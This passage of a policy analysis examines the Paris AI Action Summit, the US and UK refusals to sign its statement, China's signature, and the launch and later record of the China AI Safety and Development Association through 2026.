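The public reasons for refusing are consistent with the text. Britain had spent two summits getting governments to discuss AI's dangers to national security, and the Paris Statement barely mentioned them. But an anonymous source close to the British government thought the wording "too restrictive", according to Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, a repost of a Financial Times report. That is hard to reconcile with the official complaint that the text said too little. A government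 source quoted by PYMNTS objected to specific language that Britain had been unable to amend, but did not identify it.

The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Paris AI Summit* attributed Britain's refusal partly to alignment with the United States, an explanation Downing Street had denied. None of the official British statements gives China's signature as a reason.

### The American refusal

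The United States gave no official reason at the time for refusing to sign. Many reports used Vance's speech to explain the refusal. The speech is a reasonable guide to the administration's thinking on AI policy, but it is not an explanation for rejecting this particular text.

Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025) records his four main points: American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", excessive regulation could kill the industry, AI must stay free of ideological bias and censorship, and it should create jobs for American workers. He still wanted "international regulatory regimes", but ones that would foster AI rather than strangle it.

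Vance also warned about authoritarian governments. According to the transcript in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he said that some of them had "stolen and used AI" to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance, and that the administration would block such efforts. He told other countries to be wary of cheap, subsidised technology from such regimes, because a partnership with them meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He did not name China, but his examples of security cameras and 5G equipment left little doubt that he meant it.

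Those remarks were about stolen technology and whose products to buy. They don't show that the United States refused to sign because China was signing. The United States had signed alongside China at Bletchley Park, though under a different president.

An official from a signatory country who was present for the talks told the Financial Times that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off. CSIS reported that they also disliked the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. These objections fit the document better than Vance's complaint about regulation does, because the Statement contains no regulations and even includes a promise to help innovation "thrive". The sentence on information integrity may also have bothered the Americans, since Vance sharply attacked European rules on "so-called misinformation". However, the Financial Times and CSIS accounts come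 from anonymous or secondhand sources, and Washington has not confirmed them.

### Beijing's response

The day after the summit, a state television reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun about the Statement (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on February 12, 2025*, 2025). The closest Guo came to explaining why China had signed was to say that doing so showed its "positive attitude toward promoting development and global governance of AI".

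Guo said the summit had spoken highly of China's work on its UN resolution about helping poorer countries. Some participants may have done so, but the Statement does not mention that work and refers to General Assembly resolutions only in general terms.

An AFP reporter then asked Guo to respond to Vance's remarks and the American refusal. Guo criticised neither by name. He repeated that China took AI safety seriously and supported open-source technology, and added that it opposed dividing countries by ideology, stretching the idea of national security too far, and "politicizing trade and tech issues".

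State media were less restrained. China Daily's international edition opened its front page of 13 February with the American absence. Cao cited analysts there as saying that the absence gave China's Global AI Governance Initiative "greater relevance", and contrasted Chinese openness with an "America first" approach.

CGTN's *Why won't U.S., UK sign AI pact despite criticism* (2025) relied on two Western critics. Andrew Dudfield, of the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, said that refusing to sign risked Britain's credibility. The article also quoted Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as regretting a "missed opportunity", but he was criticising the summit, which he thought had not treated the pace of AI with enough urgency. Because the article was about the two refusals, a reader could easily take his words as a rebuke to Washington and London.

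### How much does the signature prove?

Others besides Amodei found the summit's results weak. According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign because it thought the declaration was extremely vague and unambitious. Concordia AI, which is generally sympathetic to Chinese engagement, also concluded that the summit had failed to produce concrete safety measures like those agreed at Bletchley Park and in Seoul. On this view, Beijing gained the appearance of a responsible power while giving up almost nothing.

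China does not sign every vague document that other governments offer it. In the nine months before Paris, it stayed out of two non-binding texts, the Seoul Ministerial Statement and the declaration on military AI. Its decision to sign the Paris statement is therefore some evidence of the terms it will accept, namely development, open models and a larger role for the UN. The American refusal also suggests that governments cared about the wording, even though it was general. Critics of Beijing can now cite its signature on a text that calls for "human rights based" AI.

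But none of this answers the critics' main objection, which is about safety. A Chinese company could comply with everything in the Paris Statement without testing any of its models for dangerous capabilities.

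## Did China come to Paris for AI safety or for influence?

The official reports of Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing's speech in Paris mention no specific danger from AI. Chinese scholars who spoke at other events that week said more about the dangers. On 11 February they launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they called China's equivalent of an AI safety institute. Its leading figures seem to worry about catastrophic risks, but the government that backed them probably cared more about having a place in the international discussion.

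### The scholars

The three most prominent scholars all work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister and ambassador to Britain. Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Xue Lan heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and advises the State Council, China's cabinet.

The Chinese scholars spoke at side events, not as members of Zhang's delegation. When Fu and several colleagues met French journalists on 12 February, China Daily's *Cooperation key to global AI development* (2025) called them "Chinese scholars attending the Paris AI Summit". But academics are a main channel for policy ideas in China and often advise senior leaders, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study that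 draws on dozens of interviews. The scholars' remarks in Paris therefore show what Beijing was comfortable letting well-connected experts say abroad, which is not the same as government policy.

Some of the group's remarks were close to the official line. Fu told the French journalists that China preferred cooperation with the United States but wanted "mutual respect", and that nobody should use AI "to promote hegemony". Yao Yang, another scholar in the group, said that Chinese companies were willing to share their technology but that some countries were resisting on security grounds. He gave Italy's ban on DeepSeek as an example, China Daily reported.

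### The launch of CnAISDA

CnAISDA had appeared online a few days before its launch. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), an analysis from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, described a website in English only, with many broken links and no named director. It listed eight founding members:

- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
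- three state-backed laboratories: the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- two government-affiliated think tanks: the China Center for Information Industry Development and CAICT, short for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology

Xue chaired the launch. According to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), he said the association would help carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative and represent the Chinese side in dealings with safety institutes worldwide. In his opening speech, Yao said that AI was developing at an astonishing pace, that it brought risks as well as benefits, and that Chinese research teams working on safety were growing.

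The organisers also included foreign speakers who did not share all of Beijing's views. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute wanted powerful AI systems to meet strict safety standards before release, as new medicines must. Duncan Cass-Beggs, of the Canadian think tank CIGI, argued that the UN could do only so much about the most extreme risks, such as losing control of frontier AI, and that managing them depended more on coordination among the few countries with the technology.

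At the launch, the association presented proposals that went well beyond the Paris Statement. Singer and colleagues reprint the text in both languages. The English version calls for scientific agreement on red lines and for "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The association also wanted the world to be able to stop dangerous models from spreading. These proposals are close to the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which China had not joined nine months earlier. The Chinese version is a little weaker, because it calls for early warning of such systems but doesn't mention thresholds.

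### Why a network?

Fu faced this question in Paris. She answers in Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025) that many Chinese ministries, institutions and companies work on AI safety, and that a network lets them all take part and share what they know.

Singer and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation: a network spared the government from choosing between rivals. Through the second half of 2024, several groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing to become China's official institute, and websites appeared that claimed to represent one. Geopolitechs, whose author attended side events in Paris, suggested that the network might also mean Chinese institutions lacked a common leader on AI safety and the government had not settled on an approach. These explanations are compatible with Fu's. Canada, France and India also built their institutes out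 of existing organisations.

The network's Chinese name means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", but its usual English name puts safety first and calls it an association. Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders wanted to stress safety to foreigners and development at home. That is plausible, but the English word order varied. Tsinghua's own report of the launch puts development first in its headline and safety first in its closing paragraph. Even a faithful translation can mislead, because the Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, and Chinese officials often use it for political and social stability.

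### Backing and testing capacity

Fu and Tsinghua both said that the government supported CnAISDA, but at first no official confirmed it. Concordia AI noted that public endorsement was still pending, although state media had covered the launch extensively. In a follow-up for AI Frontiers, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's powerful economic planning agency, had publicly confirmed the support by October 2025. They still found the exact relationship between CnAISDA and the government unclear.

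CnAISDA had no staff, budget or research teams of its own. Britain had set up its institute with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees. CnAISDA did not test models, but some of its members did. CAICT, the Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of AI had checked models for content the government dislikes and, in some cases, to see whether they would help a user make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues found the quality of this work sometimes hard to judge.

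The comparison with Britain is therefore fair for diplomacy, because CnAISDA gave foreign institutes that wanted to talk to China a useful point of contact. It doesn't extend to testing, because CnAISDA had no evident power to make a Chinese company hand over a model before release.

### Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio

Fu's best-known appearance was on a panel with Yoshua Bengio, who led the AI safety report that governments had backed at Bletchley Park. The Tony Blair Institute hosted the event on 10 February, although Fu's South China Morning Post article, adapted from her speech, dates it to 9 February.

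BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* reports that Fu Ying thanked Bengio for his "very, very long" report, which ran to about 400 pages in Chinese, and admitted she hadn't finished it. She was more complimentary in her article, writing that the report had received much attention in China.

Fu and Bengio disagreed mainly about open models. Fu argued that when everyone can see how a system works, people have "better opportunities to detect and solve problems", and that secrecy at the big American companies "makes people nervous". Bengio replied that openness also lets criminals misuse the technology, but he conceded that problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek than in ChatGPT.

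Both points are sound, but they concern different dangers. Openness helps researchers find faults in a model. It does much less to stop an attacker, who can also download the model and remove its safeguards. Fu's argument is therefore stronger for accidental harm and Bengio's for deliberate misuse, and Bengio's gains weight as models become more capable. Fu also had a national interest in the answer, since most Chinese developers, as she acknowledged, favour open models.

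Beijing may be less committed to openness than Fu suggested. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a collection of Asia Society essays by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, cites press reports from July 2026 that Chinese authorities were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. However, heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that they had felt no pressure to close their models.

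Fu recalled a 2019 meeting in Beijing with Henry Kissinger and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, where she told them that humanity could keep AI under control if China and the United States worked together, but that if they used advanced AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand". She blamed Washington for the poor state of relations, citing its efforts to block China's technological progress. She called geopolitical interference a third level of concern about AI safety, after the risks of today's applications and those of future systems. By this reasoning, American export controls are a safety problem as well as a trade grievance. This argument suits Beijing, but many people with no stake in China's chip supply also think that a race makes developers careless.

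Her exchange with Bengio did not stop Chinese scientists from working with him. According to Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, he and Yao met other researchers in London in April 2026, and the participants signed a statement urging countries to cooperate against AI-driven cyberattacks and biological misuse.

### Four readings of China's motives

Observers have offered four explanations for China's conduct: concern about severe risks, a wish to be included among the safety institutes, ambitions to lead developing countries, and the opening that American withdrawal created. These explanations can overlap, and they don't apply equally to everyone involved.

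Singer and colleagues conclude that the experts behind CnAISDA appear genuinely worried about severe risks, and the experts' earlier statements support this. At the World AI Conference in 2024, Yao told a Chinese audience that if humans did nothing about a far more powerful "new species", they would certainly be eliminated. He and Xue had also signed statements with Western scientists about extreme risks. These statements came before CnAISDA's launch, so the experts did not invent the concern for Paris.

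The evidence about China's leaders is more mixed. Concordia AI reported that in February 2025 the government added AI safety to the risks officials must monitor under its national emergency plan, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. In April, the official summary of a Politburo study session on AI included a warning of "unprecedented risks and challenges". But neither step required any company to test for catastrophic risks, and Singer and colleagues judge that the leaders' immediate priority was economic growth.

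In November 2024 the United States convened the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco. China was not one of the network's ten members, although individual Chinese experts joined some sessions. DigiChina read CnAISDA as an attempt to join. It could not say whether China had been absent because it was slow to create an institute, because the organisers wanted only like-minded partners, or because Beijing feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited.

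According to Geopolitechs, members of the Chinese delegation thought Washington had used the network to standardise model testing within the West and so write rules that left China out. Some Chinese experts worried that China would then feel compelled to build a rival system, and that AI governance would split into blocs.

This reading best explains the form CnAISDA took. Its founders launched it abroad with an English website and gave it a diplomatic role but no budget for testing. Singer and colleagues also conclude that the government's support "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation". Still, people who fear a catastrophe would also want to take part in global discussions. Restrictions on China's own developers would be better evidence of the leaders' concern, because they would require a sacrifice at home.

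**Leadership of developing countries.** The launch organisers said the event aimed to bridge the "AI divide" between countries, and the association asked leading AI nations to help others build their own capacity. When an audience member asked how poorer countries could take part, Yao suggested sending their students and scholars to more advanced countries, and asked the media to carry more voices from the third world. Fu pointed to China's UN resolution on the subject. This matches what Chinese diplomats had said since 2023, and it could win Beijing support from many countries. But it doesn't explain why CnAISDA's founders asked for warnings about existential risk, which few developing countries had requested.

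Singer and colleagues thought the Trump administration's doubts about AI safety might create a "leadership vacuum" that China could partly fill. The timing makes this a poor explanation for the launch itself. At the UN in September 2024, two months before Trump won the election, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had shown a slide naming a very similar network. Beijing had also agreed in May 2024 to take part in the Paris summit.

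Geopolitechs reports that Vance's attack on European regulation shocked some Chinese participants, who had assumed that the United States and the EU agreed on AI safety. A few saw a chance for closer cooperation with Europe, but most doubted it because China and the EU differ so much on ideology and policy. China probably came to Paris for other reasons and found an opportunity in the American position once there.

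### The World AI Conferences of 2025 and 2026

Singer and colleagues had named the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 as an early test of CnAISDA's influence. The results were mixed. CnAISDA hosted well-attended panels with foreign experts, some on difficult subjects such as how countries might verify an agreement on AI. AI Frontiers reported that Chinese companies also renewed their domestic safety promises under CnAISDA's name, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but that DeepSeek, which had signed the first version, was missing from the second.

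The most substantial work came from a member organisation, the Shanghai AI Lab, which worked with Concordia AI to publish a framework for managing frontier risks and the results of tests on Chinese and foreign models. The lab used testing software from the British institute, so technical methods were converging even though the governments were not formally cooperating. Elmgren, Singer and Guest nevertheless concluded that frontier safety remained "a secondary priority" for China, behind AI development and economic growth.

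At the 2026 conference, CnAISDA held a closed-door meeting on frontier AI and critical infrastructure for more than 70 people, including members of British and US delegations. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) reports that Yao described three main risks: misuse, loss of control over long-running tasks, and the erosion of people's own thinking. He also presented his team's work on automated testing. CnAISDA said it would continue research on evaluating frontier models, a more technical role than it had claimed in Paris.

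The best evidence that the concern had reached China's top leadership is Xi Jinping's speech at the same conference, in which he called for constantly improving measures "to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American research institute that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, was collecting encouraging statements, so its memo is not a balanced survey.

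Experts who attended the conference disagreed about how much had changed. Graylin reported for the Asia Society that people close to Chinese regulators still saw safety mainly as controlling information, and that loss of control was largely absent from company labs' priorities. In the same collection, Triolo called Xi's remarks groundbreaking and thought China was building a serious network of evaluators. But even he found little public evidence that the Shanghai AI Lab, the most capable evaluator, could demand access to another developer's model before release. These accounts leave the main doubt about CnAISDA unresolved, because China has more people able to test dangerous models than it had in 2025 but still no independent body with clear authority to do so.

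### Inside and outside the clubs

CnAISDA has not joined the international network of safety institutes. The members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, and the UK government became its coordinator. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published after a meeting in Seoul in July, lists the same ten members as in 2024. There appears to be no public record that CnAISDA applied or that the network refused it. India has its own institute and isn't a member either, so China's absence alone does not prove that the members excluded it.

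Meanwhile, China set up its own international AI organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at the 2025 conference, and 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, founded it in Shanghai in July 2026. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). *China fördert konkreten Betrieb von Weltorganisation für KI-Zusammenarbeit* (2026) reports that by November a Chinese planning official put the number of founding members at 38.

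This supports the reading about developing countries much more strongly than anything that happened in Paris. Beijing put its most visible diplomatic effort into an organisation for AI training and access that includes no major Western democracy. The organisation is also outside the UN, which Chinese officials usually say should lead, although Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

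### New Delhi, February 2026

China sent a lower-ranking official to the next summit, in New Delhi. Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, led the delegation, returning China's representation to its Bletchley Park level. In his plenary address on 19 February, he presented the Global AI Governance Initiative and promised support for AI in developing countries, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *I-AIIG Attends AI Impact Summit 2026 Working Group Meetings and Side Events* (2026). Liang Zheng, a Tsinghua scholar, had taken part in preparatory talks and made recommendations on the summit's final documents.

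China and the United States both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. ThePrint, an Indian news site, found both on the official list of 88 countries and international organisations. The list later grew to 91, according to Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The declaration is not binding, as Nolan (2026) notes in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. It does not mention frontier AI, so we cannot infer China's attitude to severe risks from its endorsement.

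*Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, found China "noticeably more muted" in New Delhi than in Paris, with a smaller delegation and fewer announcements. Chen promoted the World AI Conference but did not mention the new cooperation organisation that Li had proposed there. IAPS suggests that the Chinese New Year holiday, which overlapped with the summit, may partly explain the low profile. The American delegation rejected global governance of AI outright at the summit, but China made little visible effort to take advantage. It saved its larger announcements for Shanghai, where it was the host.
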